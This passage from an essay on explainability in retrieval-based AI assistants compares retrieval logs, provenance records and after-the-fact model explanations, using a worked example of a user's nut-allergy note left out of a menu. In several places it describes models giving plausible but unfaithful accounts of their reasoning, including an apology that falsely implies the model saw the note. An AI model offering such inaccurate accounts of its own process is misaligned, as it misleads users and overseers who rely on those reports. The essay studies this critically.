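The philosopher Donald Davidson used "rationalise" in almost the opposite sense. In *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), a reason rationalises an action when it explains the action by showing what the agent wanted and believed. Davidson argued that this is a kind of causal explanation. A person can have a good reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. For example, Ana may know that walking is good for her and walk to a restaurant, but only because she missed the bus. Her health would justify the walk, but on Davidson's view it would explain the walk only if her concern for it had caused her to walk.

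A rationalisation in Davidson's sense names the reason that caused the action, and it is false if it names a different cause. In the everyday sense, a rationalisation gives a justification when someone asked for an explanation. "The menu contains no nuts" is a good justification for serving it to Ana, however the assistant arrived at it. That is enough if she only wants to know whether tonight's dinner is safe, but she needs an explanation if she also wants to know whether she can rely on the assistant next week.

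### Readable systems and logged systems

One way to avoid rationalisation is to build a system that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Explanations of an opaque model often come from a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that if the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the original. Since it isn't, the explanation must be wrong for some inputs. If it matches the original 90% of the time, one person in ten gets a wrong explanation, and people can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

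Rudin recommends models whose workings explain their predictions. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. She compares it with three short rules about age, sex and the number of previous offences, which predict re-arrest about as accurately. A defendant can check these rules against their own record. She argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least where the data consists of meaningful facts such as age.

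Her case is harder to extend to text, since nobody has written a short list of rules that can plan dinners as flexibly as a language model. But parts of a retrieval system could use such rules. A designer could have the system include every note tagged "allergy" whenever a request concerns food. That rule would then be the reason Ana's note was in the context.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2022). Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm as a whole, for example that the system ranks notes by similarity to the request and passes on the top five. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. A reader of the code might discover that it discards notes more than a year old before ranking the rest. Run transparency means knowing what happened on one occasion,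 with particular hardware and data, for example that Ana's allergy note came second with a score of 0.71.

A log provides run transparency, and only for the steps that somebody decided to log. It can be completely accurate without making the system readable. Compare two invented log entries:

- Note 17 included: request concerns food, note has tag "allergy".
- Note 17 included: similarity 0.71, rank 2 of 40.

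Software could write either entry at the moment of selection, and both could be true. Ana can use the entry about the tag to judge whether the reason is sensible and to predict that the note will be selected the next time she asks about food. The similarity entry gives the number that determined the selection, but she cannot tell from it why the number was 0.71 or whether a request for macarons would score as high.

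Transparency by design therefore covers both readable and logged systems, and readable systems offer the stronger form. A readable system works through reasons that a person can follow, while a logged system records steps that may themselves remain opaque. Ananny and Crawford warn in *Seeing without knowing* that people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works. A readable system still needs a log. The allergy rule describes what should happen, but only a record of the run can show that the rule failed in June because the note had lost its tag.

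Readability also depends on the reader. Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that people use "transparency" both for a property of a system and for the situation of a person trying to understand it. Forty similarity scores may be what an engineer needs to find a fault, even if Ana can't learn anything from them.

### Why timing is not the dividing line

An account is not necessarily more faithful because it appears earlier, although some evidence on citations seems to suggest that it is. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, an earlier version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) discuss systems that write the whole answer first and then run a separate search for passages to cite. They call these citations unfaithful by design because they do not reflect how the model produced the answer. Citations that the model writes as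 part of the answer may be faithful, but this is not guaranteed.

The separate search is a problem because it has no information about what produced the answer, not because it runs later. An account written during the run can lack the same information. Accounts can be written during or after the run, and in either case they may or may not track what produced the answer, so there are four kinds of account.

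| | The process tracks the cause | The process need not track the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **During the run** | A software log of the scores used to select items | A "reason" field that the model fills in when it requests a search |
| **After the run** | A replay with one item removed | The model's later story about its answer |

The software log tracks the cause of the selection because the retriever records the same scores it uses to pick the notes. If the allergy note had scored 0.40 instead of 0.71, both the selection and the log would have been different.

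The "reason" field records only what the model wrote, although it is easy to mistake for such a log. In an agentic system, the model might request a search for "Ana dietary restrictions" and fill in the field with "checking for allergies before planning the meal". The software stores these words with an exact time, next to the scores. But the model might write the same reason if it searches for dietary restrictions before every meal plan, or if it is following an example in its instructions.

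In a replay, an investigator might run the June request again in July without the allergy note and find that almond cake replaces the sorbet. The resulting explanation is fully post-hoc, coming a month after the request, but it depends on what the note does. Duplicate notes and facts that the model learned in training can make a replay misleading. Replays also require the same model and stored items, which the company may have replaced by July.

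The model's later explanation has the weakest connection to the run, though it may have some. When the same model rereads the same text, it repeats much of its earlier internal computation, so some trace of the real cause could in principle shape the explanation, but the ordinary design doesn't ensure this. Some causes are also missing from the text. Models usually pick each word partly at random, and if a random draw led to sorbet instead of panna cotta, the model cannot discover that by rereading the conversation.

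### Where the links in a record come from

A real record usually mixes these kinds of account. In their survey of agent provenance, Wang and colleagues therefore propose labelling every link in a record with one of four origins. They keep this label separate from the time when the link appeared.

The software records an instrumented link as it runs, for example "the system gave note 17 to the model". Anyone with the log can reproduce the link without judging what the text means. Links that show which step used an item or generated a piece of text are always instrumented.

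A declared link is one that the agent asserts about itself, such as a citation the model writes or the "reason" field. Wang and colleagues consider declared links the weakest. A citation may name a passage that had no effect on the answer, and the agent may not mention a memory that did. They treat the written reasoning that many models produce before an answer in the same way. The model generates that text too, and observing it is not the same as observing the computation behind the answer.

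An inferred link is one that a person or another model assigns afterwards. The claim that an answer depended on a note is always inferred, because establishing it takes a replay or a similar test. A judgement that a note supports an answer is inferred if an independent reader makes it and declared if the agent does.

A derived link is one that a program computes from links already in the record. Suppose the software logged that a background process turned Ana's March conversation into a note, and that the note later went into the context for the menu. The program could follow this path and add a link from the conversation to the menu. Wang and colleagues call such links candidates, because they show only that content may have passed along the path.

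The labels don't match the columns of the table exactly. Software logs are labelled "instrumented", and both the "reason" field and the after-the-fact explanation are labelled "declared". But "inferred" covers both a careful replay and a reader's guess from the transcript, and only the replay tracks the cause. An inferred link is only as reliable as the method used to infer it, so the record should name that method too.

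Wang and colleagues also allow software to log one kind of causal link directly. When software starts a step in response to an event, the step depends on the event by construction. Similarly, if the code always passes on the five highest-scoring notes, we know without an experiment that the scores determined the selection. No comparable rule connects the notes in the context to the words of the menu.

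### The argument for recorded reasons

The case for trusting the record over the model's later account can be set out in four premises:

1. A faithful account must depend on what caused the behaviour.
2. A record written by the retriever depends on what caused the selection.
3. A model's later account need not depend on what caused its answer.
4. The selection explains enough of the answer.

So the record is the more faithful account of the answer.

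Premise 1 is false if it is about single accounts. An account is faithful if it matches the process it describes, and it can match by accident. The readers in the job-applicant study described the influences on their intelligence judgements almost perfectly, apparently from common knowledge. Similarly, if the allergy note did keep almond cake off Ana's menu, an explanation that cites the note is faithful even if the model cites such notes by default.

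The premise is much more plausible as a claim about sources of explanations. When different causes leave the same traces in the visible text, a source that ignores the causes will sometimes be wrong, and its wrong explanations will look like its right ones. Ana usually has only one explanation and no independent way to check it, so her confidence in it can only be as good as the source's general reliability.

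If a system is designed to do the same thing on every run, an unchanging explanation can be faithful about what normally happens, but not about each run. For example, an app that filters every menu for allergens might carry a printed notice to that effect. The notice is reliable only because somebody who knew the design wrote it, and would have written something else about a different design. It doesn't depend on individual runs, so if the filter crashes one evening, the notice will be false and will not change.

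However, a record that depends on the selection is not necessarily faithful. If a programming error swapped the labels of two notes in the log, the log would still change whenever the selection changed, so it would pass the sensitivity test while naming the wrong note every time. Premises 1 and 2 together therefore show only that the record meets one requirement of a faithful account, which must also identify the selected note correctly.

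The larger problem is the step to the conclusion. Premise 2 is about the selection, whereas premise 3 and the conclusion are about the answer. Only premise 4 connects the two, so the argument fails without it. Suppose that Ana's allergy note is in the context for 100 menus and changes 30 of them. A reader who takes every logged note to be an influence will be right about 30 menus. Suppose also that the model's after-the-fact explanations cite the note as an influence on 40 menus, including 28 of the 30 it changed. The explanations will be right about 86 menus, because they also correctly leave the note out for 58 of the 70 it didn't change. General information about which dishes tend to contain nuts might be enough to produce explanations this accurate. Although the log contains no errors, the explanations identify more accurately which menus the note changed.

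The log records only the selection of the note. Readers make a mistake when they conclude from it that the note changed the answer, and the four-premise argument encourages that mistake by treating the record as an account of the answer.

What counts as "enough" in premise 4 also depends on the question. If Ana asks why the assistant failed to consider her allergy, and the log shows that the note about it never reached the context, the selection explains nearly everything. But it may explain almost nothing if she asks why she got sorbet instead of panna cotta.

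Post-hoc explanation also has good arguments in its favour. Investigators generally have to establish afterwards what influenced an answer, so a rule against later explanations would exclude the best evidence there is. Later explanations can also answer questions that nobody foresaw. A log from June, for example, has no entry for why the assistant did not suggest macarons, or for what it would suggest if Ana deleted the note. Zachary Lipton adds in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that explaining a model after the fact lets designers keep an opaque model that performs well. He also notes that the explanations people give one another may be post-hoc. Morris and colleagues show that a report made after a choice can still contain more about the causes of that choice than a well-informed observer could infer.

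These replies are effective against a general preference for whatever was written first. They give less support to a model's unaided explanation of its answer, which may be convenient and often right, but might have been the same even if the answer had a different cause. A later explanation can also be based on the record, in which case there is no need to choose between them.

The argument can therefore support at most a narrower conclusion. When the selection largely determines the answer and the logging software works correctly, the record is a more reliable guide to the reasons for the answer than an explanation the model writes later without the record. Premise 1 is safe enough as a claim about sources. The other three premises are claims about how retrievers and language models behave, and each needs its own test against the evidence, beginning with what a retriever can record when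 it selects an item.

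## What a retrieval record contains

A useful retrieval record describes both the items in the store and the search that chose among them. Checking whether the record depends on what caused the selection is easiest when the selection rule is simple enough to work through by hand.

PROV, a standard for describing provenance published by the World Wide Web Consortium in 2013, makes this distinction in general terms. An entity is a thing, such as a document or Ana's allergy note. An activity happens over a period of time, such as the June search for her dinner plans, and can use entities and produce new ones. An agent is the person, company or program responsible for an activity, in this case the assistant's software.

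Wang and colleagues apply a similar split to records of AI agents. A simple log may put a search, its settings and its results into one entry. They separate the search, which has an actor and a start and end time, from the passages it returned, whose content someone can compare with other texts. This is useful in a memory because one note can appear in the results of hundreds of searches, with the same author each time but a rank that applies only to that search.

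### Fields for the item

The item metadata for Ana's note might look like this:

| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Conversation of 12 March, eighth message | What is the note based on? |
| Time | Ana said it on 12 March; the system stored it on 13 March | How old is the information? |
| Author | Ana stated the fact; a background process wrote the note | Whose word is it? |
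| Transformation | A model condensed three sentences into one | What could the rewriting have lost or added? |
| Version | Third wording, from 2 May | Which wording did the system hold in June? |
| Validity | Still in force | Has anyone corrected or withdrawn it? |

The time field needs two dates, one for when the note was written and one for when Ana said what it reports, because a note from yesterday may report something she said months ago. The author and transformation fields matter most when a note turns out to be wrong. If a note mistakenly says that Ana has her sister's allergy, these fields help an investigator find out whether Ana misspoke or the model misread her.

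In *Remembering Through Change*, Tang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a memory system that keeps much of this information. It is designed for agents that handle both images and text, and it stores each fact with its date, images and place in the original conversation. When a value changes between sessions, the system adds a separate entry that labels the change as a replacement, an update or an addition, lists the values in order, and links each value to the fact that supports it. In their example, an agent sees the same backpack several times while shopping online, and the user later asks whether an earlier offer was both cheaper and in stock. The agent could not answer this from a memory that kept only the latest price.

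The same history can prevent a false explanation. Suppose Ana called her allergy mild in March and reported in May that a test had shown it to be severe. If the store keeps only the newest wording, an investigator checking the note behind an April menu will conclude that the assistant ignored a severe allergy. If the store keeps the versions in order, the investigator can see that the note still said "mild" when the assistant searched in April. Wang and colleagues add that software can log this succession directly only if the store numbers its versions. Otherwise somebody has to infer which note replaced which.

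In PROV, invalidating an entity ends its existence. Wang and colleagues redefine invalidation for agent records, so that the entry remains but is marked as no longer fit to use. If the company deleted the note about the sister's allergy, the record of the June search would refer to an item that nobody could inspect.

### Fields for the search

The other half of the record describes one selection event:

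| Field | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "dinner plans Friday" | What did the system search for? |
| Retriever version | Scoring rule 2.1 with the April embedding model | Which rule and model produced the scores? |
| Filters | Only notes from Ana's account | What did the system exclude before scoring? |
| Score components | Recency 0.03, importance 0.90, relevance 0.35 | What raised or lowered this item's score? |
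| Rank | Fourth | Which items did better? |
| Cut-off | Two places | How high did an item have to rank? |
| Near misses | The next few items and their scores | What almost got in? |
| Exact text delivered | The words added to the context | What could the model read? |

A retrieval record needs a separate field for the query because a model may have rewritten Ana's request before the search. It also needs the retriever version because a new embedding model can give the same note and query a different score. Filters need a separate entry from scores because a filtered-out item never receives a score, and its absence from the ranking would otherwise look like a fault in the log.

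*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) gives an example of such a record from the maintenance of computer systems. An agent investigating a report of failed database connections first retrieves guidance. The record holds the query, the identifiers of the three passages retrieved and their total length, 2,840 tokens. It does not list everything the agent could have searched. Vispute and Kadam call this principle "retrieval provenance over availability provenance".

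"The assistant had access to Ana's notes" is true of every menu the assistant has written for her, whether or not her allergy note was in the context. An explanation based on availability would therefore stay the same when the selection changed, so it fails the sensitivity test. It could also mislead Ana, who might assume that the assistant had considered all her notes.

An identifier alone may not be enough to recover the text the model received. If somebody edits a passage in July, its identifier will no longer lead to the words the model received in June. The system may also have shortened the passage before adding it to the context. A log entry for note 17 looks the same whether the model received "tree-nut allergy, mild, diagnosed 2019" or "has an allergy", although only the first names the allergen. The safest option is to store the delivered text itself. Storing the note's version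 number and the exact rule for shortening it takes less space and still allows somebody to reproduce the text.

Near misses are an exception to the principle, because they never entered the context. They are worth keeping because people also ask why an item was left out, and a list of the selected items doesn't show how close that item came. The list of near misses can be limited to the next ten items, which take little space, whereas a copy of every score for every search may take more space than the notes.

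Vispute and Kadam also want the record to include the agent's reasons for each step, and argue that nobody can reliably reconstruct these later. In their example, two agents check the same network component. One is working down a list of possible faults, while the other has spotted a clue in the error message. The actions and results are identical, so an investigator who sees only those can't tell which agent had which reason. The same could happen with two agents that search for Ana's dietary restrictions.

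This is a good argument for writing reasons down early, but Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent fills in these fields itself and may produce a coherent explanation that doesn't match how it made the decision. A retriever with a fixed rule avoids this problem because its reasons for a selection are the numbers it compared.

### Scoring Ana's notes

*Generative Agents* (2023) introduced a selection rule that people can check with a calculator. The project simulated a village whose characters each had a language model and a growing list of memories. Whenever a character had to decide what to do, the software scored the memories for recency, importance and relevance and gave the model the highest-scoring ones. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use this scheme.

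A simplified version adds up three numbers between 0 and 1:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency is 0.995^*h*, where *h* is the number of hours since the system last retrieved the note. It halves about every six days. Importance is a rating that a language model gave the note when the system stored it. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the note and the query.

Suppose Ana's store holds four notes and the context has room for two. The allergy note dates from March, but the system last retrieved it 30 days before the June request. The values are invented.

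| Note | Hours | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score | Score without recency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free on Friday | 2 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.89 | 0.90 |
| Liked a pasta restaurant | 168 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1.53 | 1.10 |
| Bought a pan | 24 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Allergic to tree nuts | 720 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.28 | 1.25 |

The notes about Friday and the pasta restaurant take the two places. The allergy note comes last, behind the note about the pan, so the model plans a Friday dinner without any information about nuts.

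If Ana saw only the total of 1.28, she could tell that the note was outranked but not why. The components show that it has by far the highest importance in the store but gets almost nothing for recency. Without the recency term, it would rank first.

The allergy note needed about 0.25 more points to overtake the pasta restaurant. It would have gained them if the system had retrieved it within the previous ten days, or if its relevance had been just over 0.60 instead of 0.35. Even the maximum importance rating would have left it too low, at 1.38. "The note was too old" and "the note was too unlike the request" are therefore both fair explanations, because changing either would have put the allergy in the context. The record contains the numbers for both, but whoever explains the omission still has to choose what to mention.

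Premise 2 holds for this rule because the code picks the highest totals, so any change in the components that alters the selection also alters the logged numbers. A reader can also add up the components and check that the ranking follows from them. This would catch an arithmetic error, but not a correct sum next to the wrong note.

The inputs are harder to explain than the addition. In the original system, a model rates importance by judging how poignant a memory is, on a scale from brushing one's teeth to a break-up or a college acceptance. A nut allergy is medically serious but not very poignant, so an importance score of 0.90 may be too high. Including the wording of the rating prompt in the record would help an engineer notice this problem. Relevance comes from a neural network, and a value such as 0.35 is much harder to explain than a total of 1.28.

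The original rule also has a step that the simplified one leaves out. Before adding, it rescales each component so that the lowest value in the store becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Ana's notes would then score 1.90 for Friday, 1.67 for the pasta restaurant, 1.004 for the pan and 1.000 for the allergy. The allergy still misses out. If the designers dropped recency from this version, the allergy would rank second instead of first, which would still earn it a place. (The original also measures time in hours of the simulated world, and it includes as many of the top memories as fit in the context instead of a fixed number.)

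Rescaling makes every score depend on the rest of the store. If Ana deleted the note about the pan, the Friday note's score would drop from 1.90 to 1.78, although the note itself had not changed. A log of rescaled scores is therefore hard to interpret unless it also contains the raw values.

If a system measures recency from the last retrieval, each note it selects counts as fresh again, while the notes it leaves out continue to age. Leaving out the allergy once therefore makes the system more likely to leave it out again. *Generative Agents* also keeps only the most recent access time for each memory, so a new retrieval overwrites the time used to calculate the previous score.

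Suppose Ana complains, "Why did you ignore my nut allergy?" A search on those words will probably retrieve the allergy note and reset the time since it was last retrieved. If an engineer then recalculates the June scores from the store, the note will get a recency score of nearly 1 and a total of about 2.25. It will appear to have ranked first in June, when it ranked last. The engineer can avoid this mistake only if the software saved the values during the June search.

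### Explaining what is missing

Database researchers call questions about missing results why-not questions, after work such as *Why not?* (Chapman and Jagadish, 2009). One method of answering them finds the step that removed the missing result. Others find a small change to the data or the query that would bring it back. For rankings, this can be a change to the weights or to the number of results returned.

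All of these methods work on Ana's record. The allergy note passed the filter but missed the cut-off. It would have been included if the system had retrieved it more recently, if the context had had room for four notes, or if the designers had given recency a weight of 0.37 instead of 1. Ana may be satisfied to know that the note missed the cut-off, but an engineer who wants to prevent the next omission needs the weights.

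Finding the step that removed an item isn't always enough to repair the system. Suppose the software had first discarded all notes it hadn't retrieved in the past 20 days, then scored the rest. That filter would have removed the allergy note, and a log entry identifying the filter as the cause would be accurate. But if the filter were turned off, the note would rank fourth and still be left out. The record shows which step removed the note, but someone has to calculate what the later steps would have done.

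The model that wrote the menu cannot supply any of these explanations by itself. Its context mentioned Friday and pasta, and would have been the same if Ana had never brought up an allergy. The model could not tell from that context whether the store held an allergy note that the retriever did not return.

When Ana complains, the system runs the model again. This time her question mentions the allergy, and the search may also retrieve the note, so the model has information it lacked when it planned the menu. It may well apologise for overlooking her allergy, which would falsely suggest that it had the note and failed to use it. Ana has little reason to doubt the apology, because it sounds like an admission of fault.

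Li and colleagues measured omissions of this kind in their InMind benchmark, which includes the macaron task. They used a judging model to check whether the context each system delivered for an indirect request contained the needed fact. They did not show the model the system's answer, so a lucky answer could not influence the judgement. This test was possible only because the researchers had the delivered text.

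With a small embedding model, the six memory systems put the fact into the context in 0.8% to 5.6% of these deliberately hard requests. A larger embedding model raised the rate for every system, but never above 12.0%.

One published exchange shows how hard it is to notice when a system hasn't retrieved a relevant note. When asked about allergies, a system called xMemory correctly recalled that the user had developed hives after eating trail mix. When asked for macarons, it gave a recipe with 110 grams of almond flour. It also suggested a mango filling for the user's "mango obsession", apparently from another stored note, and added advice on egg safety for pregnant readers. The answer looks personal and careful, so a user could easily assume that the system had considered all its stored notes about them. Li and colleagues point out that people usually test a memory by asking what it remembers,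 and retrieval handles such questions well. A list of the notes in the context would be a better test.

A short list of near misses would often fail to explain these omissions. The fact needed in an InMind task is no more similar to the request than unrelated notes are, so it could rank anywhere in the store. The original query, the retriever version and a copy of the store seem least interesting to Ana, but with them an engineer can explain an omission nobody anticipated by calculating the missing note's score afterwards and comparing it with the cut-off.

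In an agentic system, the list of queries may be more useful than the scores. One of the six systems, A-RAG, could plan its own searches over as many as fifteen steps, but the fact still reached its context in at most 11.2% of tasks. Li and colleagues explain why with the example of a user who owns a cat and asks about using lilies as a table decoration. Many lilies are poisonous to cats, but a search for anything that might make lilies dangerous to this user finds nothing, because no stored note resembles that question. The agent has to think of cats and search for whether the user has one. A log would show whether it ran that search, but not why the model did or didn't think of it.

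The omission can also happen long before the request. MemoryOS, another of the systems, gives the model a user profile with every request and retrieves further notes, but the needed fact reached the model's context in at most 7.2% of tasks. To explain why the profile lacked a fact, an investigator would need a record of how the system wrote the profile, because the search in June did not affect what the profile contained.

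With the larger embedding model, A-RAG's context contained the fact in 14 of the 125 tasks, but only 9 of its answers passed. In at least five tasks, therefore, the model gave an unsuitable answer despite having the fact. The record is enough to rule out retrieval as the cause of those failures, but not to explain them.

### How databases trace a result

Tracing where results come from is an old problem in databases, which store information in tables and answer queries by filtering and combining rows. Because these operations follow exact rules, researchers could define precisely what a result came from. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes why-provenance, the rows that account for a result's existence, from where-provenance, the places its values were copied from.

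*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates both with an online travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A user asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat tour. One result is BayTours, 415-1200.

BayTours offers boat tours to Santa Cruz and to Monterey, and either is enough to put it in the results. Its why-provenance therefore consists of two sets of rows:

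- the BayTours agency row and the Santa Cruz tour
- the BayTours agency row and the Monterey tour

The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell in the phone column of the agency row. The tours help explain why BayTours is in the results, but the number was not copied from either of them.

Removing either of the two tours leaves the result unchanged, as with two notes about the same allergy. Why-provenance lists both tours. The database can work out from the query which sets of records are sufficient for the result, whereas someone investigating a language model has to find them by experiment.

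Where-provenance can also distinguish processes that always produce the same output. An agency's name appears in both tables, so a programmer can write the query to copy it from either one. Cheney and colleagues show that the two versions return identical results but have different where-provenance. The smallest sets of rows that are enough to produce a result are the same for both versions. Yuan and colleagues needed a similar distinction for language models, between the fact an answer depends on and the passage the model read, but in a database the equivalents of both can be determined exactly.

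*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) expresses this kind of tracing as algebra. Each row gets a letter. When a result needs two rows together, the database multiplies their letters, and when there are alternative ways to produce the result, it adds the expressions for each. A semiring is any system of addition and multiplication that obeys the usual rules for combining the two but need not allow subtraction.

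Suppose that a simple program warns Ana about any dish that contains something she is allergic to. It has three rows:

| Letter | Row |
|---|---|
| *p* | Ana is allergic to tree nuts (note from March) |
| *q* | Ana is allergic to tree nuts (note from May) |
| *r* | Macarons contain tree nuts |

The program can produce a warning about macarons by matching *p* with *r* or by matching *q* with *r*. The provenance of the warning is

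*p* · *r* + *q* · *r* = (*p* + *q*) · *r*

Anyone can now use the expression to test what would happen if any of the rows were missing, without running the program again. They replace the letter of each missing row with 0 and the other letters with 1. With all three rows present, the expression equals 2, the number of ways to produce the warning. Without the March note, it equals 1, so the warning remains. Without both notes, or without the row about macarons, it equals 0 and the warning disappears.

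The algebra also preserves differences that a plain list of sources loses. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results both draw on rows *r* and *s*. The first has provenance 2*r*² + *rs* and the second has 2*s*² + *rs*, where 2*s*² means that there are two ways to produce the result by using row *s* twice. If *s* turns out to be unreliable, setting it to 0 leaves 2*r*² for the first result and 0 for the second, so only the first still has support.

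This algebra does not transfer directly to Ana's retriever, because it covers queries in which an additional row can create results but never remove any. In a ranking with two places, a new note can push an old one out. The allergy note was left out partly because other notes scored higher, so an explanation of its omission has to mention notes that have nothing to do with allergies. The record therefore needs the cut-off and the competing scores as well as the item's own history.

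Language models are even harder to trace, because they don't combine notes by rules that anyone can write as sums and products. In *Generative Agents*, the model is periodically asked to draw general conclusions from a character's memories and to cite memories as grounds for each one. For example, it concludes that one character cares deeply about a study of gentrification, and it cites four memories by number. The software saves the conclusion with pointers to those memories. The result looks like why-provenance, but the model wrote the list, and nothing guarantees that the conclusion depended on those memories. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the links are declared, whereas the retriever's scores are instrumented.

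Databases also offer a precedent for the choice between recording and reconstructing. Cheney and colleagues call provenance tracking eager when the system carries provenance along as it runs, and lazy when someone works it out later from the source data, the result and the query. The eager approach takes extra time and storage, but it still works after the source data is gone. The lazy approach adds no work during the run and requires no changes to the system, but it needs the source data. If that data is still available and the query is exact, a lazy reconstruction can be as faithful as a record.

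If the company that runs Ana's assistant keeps dated copies of the store, including the access times, it can log a few fields for each search and recalculate the rest when somebody asks. If it overwrites notes and access times, it has to save the scores during the search, because by the time Ana complains, the store will no longer contain the numbers that kept her allergy off the list.

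## When the recorded reason is a learned similarity score

The log of the June search includes a relevance score of 0.35 for Ana's allergy note, but does not show what in the note or the request produced that score. Many retrievers rank items only by a learned score like this one.

### One query, two retrievers

Suppose that Ana's store has grown to 1,000 notes and the assistant searches it for "Italian dinner". BM25, the word-matching method, adds up a contribution from each word in the query:

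contribution = idf × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word appears in the note, and *L* is the note's length divided by the average length. The first factor, inverse document frequency (idf), makes rare words count for more. In one version it is ln(*N* / (1 + *n*)), where *N* is the number of notes and *n* is the number that contain the word. Designers set the constant *k*, often to 1.2, to limit how much repetition can add to the score, and *b*, often to 0.75, to control the penalty for long notes.

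If 9 notes contain "Italian" and 99 contain "dinner", "Italian" has an idf of 4.61 and "dinner" has an idf of 2.30. In a note of average length, a word that appears once adds its idf to the score, and a word that appears twice adds 1.375 times its idf. The table splits the BM25 scores of three invented notes by word and also lists made-up scores from a dense retriever.

| Note | "Italian" | "dinner" | BM25 score | Dense similarity |
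|---|---|---|---|---|
| For dinner Ana likes Italian, especially Italian soups | 6.33 | 2.30 | 8.63 | 0.83 |
| Ana prefers to eat dinner before eight o'clock | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.64 |
| Ana is allergic to tree nuts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |

Anyone who knows the formula can explain the BM25 ranking from this table. The first note ranks first mainly because it contains "Italian", which is rare in the store, and the second "Italian" is worth 1.73 points. If the query were only "dinner", the first two notes would tie. The per-word scores can also show where the rule is crude. A note that said "Ana hated the Italian dinner" would score well too, because "hated" is not in the query and affects the sum only by making the note longer.

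The log entry "similarity 0.83, rank 1" is an equally accurate record of what decided the dense ranking. The score can also be split as exactly as BM25's, because it is the inner product of two vectors. If each vector has 768 entries, the software can log 768 products that add up to 0.83. Unlike the parts of a BM25 score, which correspond to words, these products correspond to vector positions whose meanings nobody has documented.

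### What a similarity score can hide

Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that a similarity score combines several relationships between texts. Two texts may score highly because they mean the same thing, concern related subjects, or merely share words, or because one answers the other, and the score does not distinguish these cases.

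In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured some of these hidden influences. They built pairs of documents that differed in one respect and compared their scores on 250 queries per test. The retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the relevant sentence first, repeated the name in the query, or spelled it exactly as the query did.

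The researchers then combined these influences. For the query "Who is the publisher of Assassin's Creed Unity?", one document repeated the game's name and mentioned its mixed reviews. The other contained the answer, Ubisoft, between sentences about a town in Nigeria. Eight retrievers scored the document with the answer higher in only 0.4% to 8.0% of such pairs. The pairs were built as a worst case, and a document mostly about a Nigerian town is arguably a poor match for the query. The results still show that a high score is weak evidence that a document contains what the user asked for.

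Premise 2, that the retriever's record depends on what caused the selection, still holds, because the log would have changed if the score had. The record is faithful but explains little. Ana cannot tell from "0.83" whether the retriever selected the note for its subject or its brevity, or whether it would still select the note if she reworded it. To find out, she needs interpretability research on the retriever, which studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

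### Explaining a ranking afterwards

A retriever is easier to investigate than the language model that writes the answer. An engineer who has the two texts and the right version of the retriever can delete a word and recompute the score in moments, without the random variation that complicates rerunning a language model.

*Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) surveys early work of this kind. In one experiment it describes, researchers deleted words from documents one at a time and found that a neural ranker's score depended on only a few words, often ones that also appeared in the query. As with duplicate notes, deleting one word at a time can miss an influence if a note contains both "allergic" and "allergy".

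Another approach trains a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the ranker. A system called EXS makes many copies of a document with different words missing, has the ranker score them, fits a weighted sum of words to the scores, and uses the weights as the explanation. In a user study, people rated EXS about as complete and transparent as a rival system that ranked documents by readable features, but such ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Anand and colleagues remark that a surprising number of papers claim interpretability based on a few examples.

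A researcher can test how faithfully a surrogate copies a ranker by comparing their rankings. Singh and Anand (2016), in *Posthoc Interpretability of Learning to Rank Models using Secondary Training Data*, did this with data from a commercial search engine. They trained surrogates to copy a ranker that used more than 100 features, but gave some surrogates only 24 readable ones, such as whether the query's words appeared in the document. The best of these put about 73% of document pairs in the same order as the original ranker (a Kendall's tau of 0.46), compared with 50% for guessing. The best surrogate with all the features reached about 93% (a tau of 0.87).

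The surrogate with readable features ordered more than a quarter of the pairs differently from the original, but about 55% of its top ten results were relevant, compared with 56% for the original. A developer who looked only at the quality of the results would have thought it an excellent copy. The experiment is ten years old and did not involve a dense retriever, so its figures may not carry over, but it is still easy to assume that a surrogate with similarly good results ranks documents the same way.

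Newer methods trace a similarity score back through the network. Because the score depends on two texts, these methods assign credit to pairs of words, one from each text. Opitz and colleagues describe a version in which the credits are guaranteed to add up to the score, but the developer must first fine-tune the retriever. In their example, the sum of the credits was within 0.001 of the score, which was 0.618.

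A split can add up to the score without being faithful. For example, a split could give the whole 0.83 to the pair "dinner" and "soups". Opitz and colleagues conclude that no current method is guaranteed to be faithful, and suggest treating each as a separate piece of evidence. Which method looks better may also depend on the measure of faithfulness, since the disagreement that Shanklin and colleagues proved concerns explanations of this type.

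Fayyaz and colleagues show how such evidence can still be useful. They first split the scores of 60 failed searches by word. In one search, "esteban gomez" in the query had failed to match "estevao gomes" in the document. They treated patterns like this as hypotheses and built the controlled pairs to test them. Ana's engineer could do the same on a small scale by rewording the note that an attribution method picks out and checking whether the score changes as predicted.

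### Retrievers built to be readable

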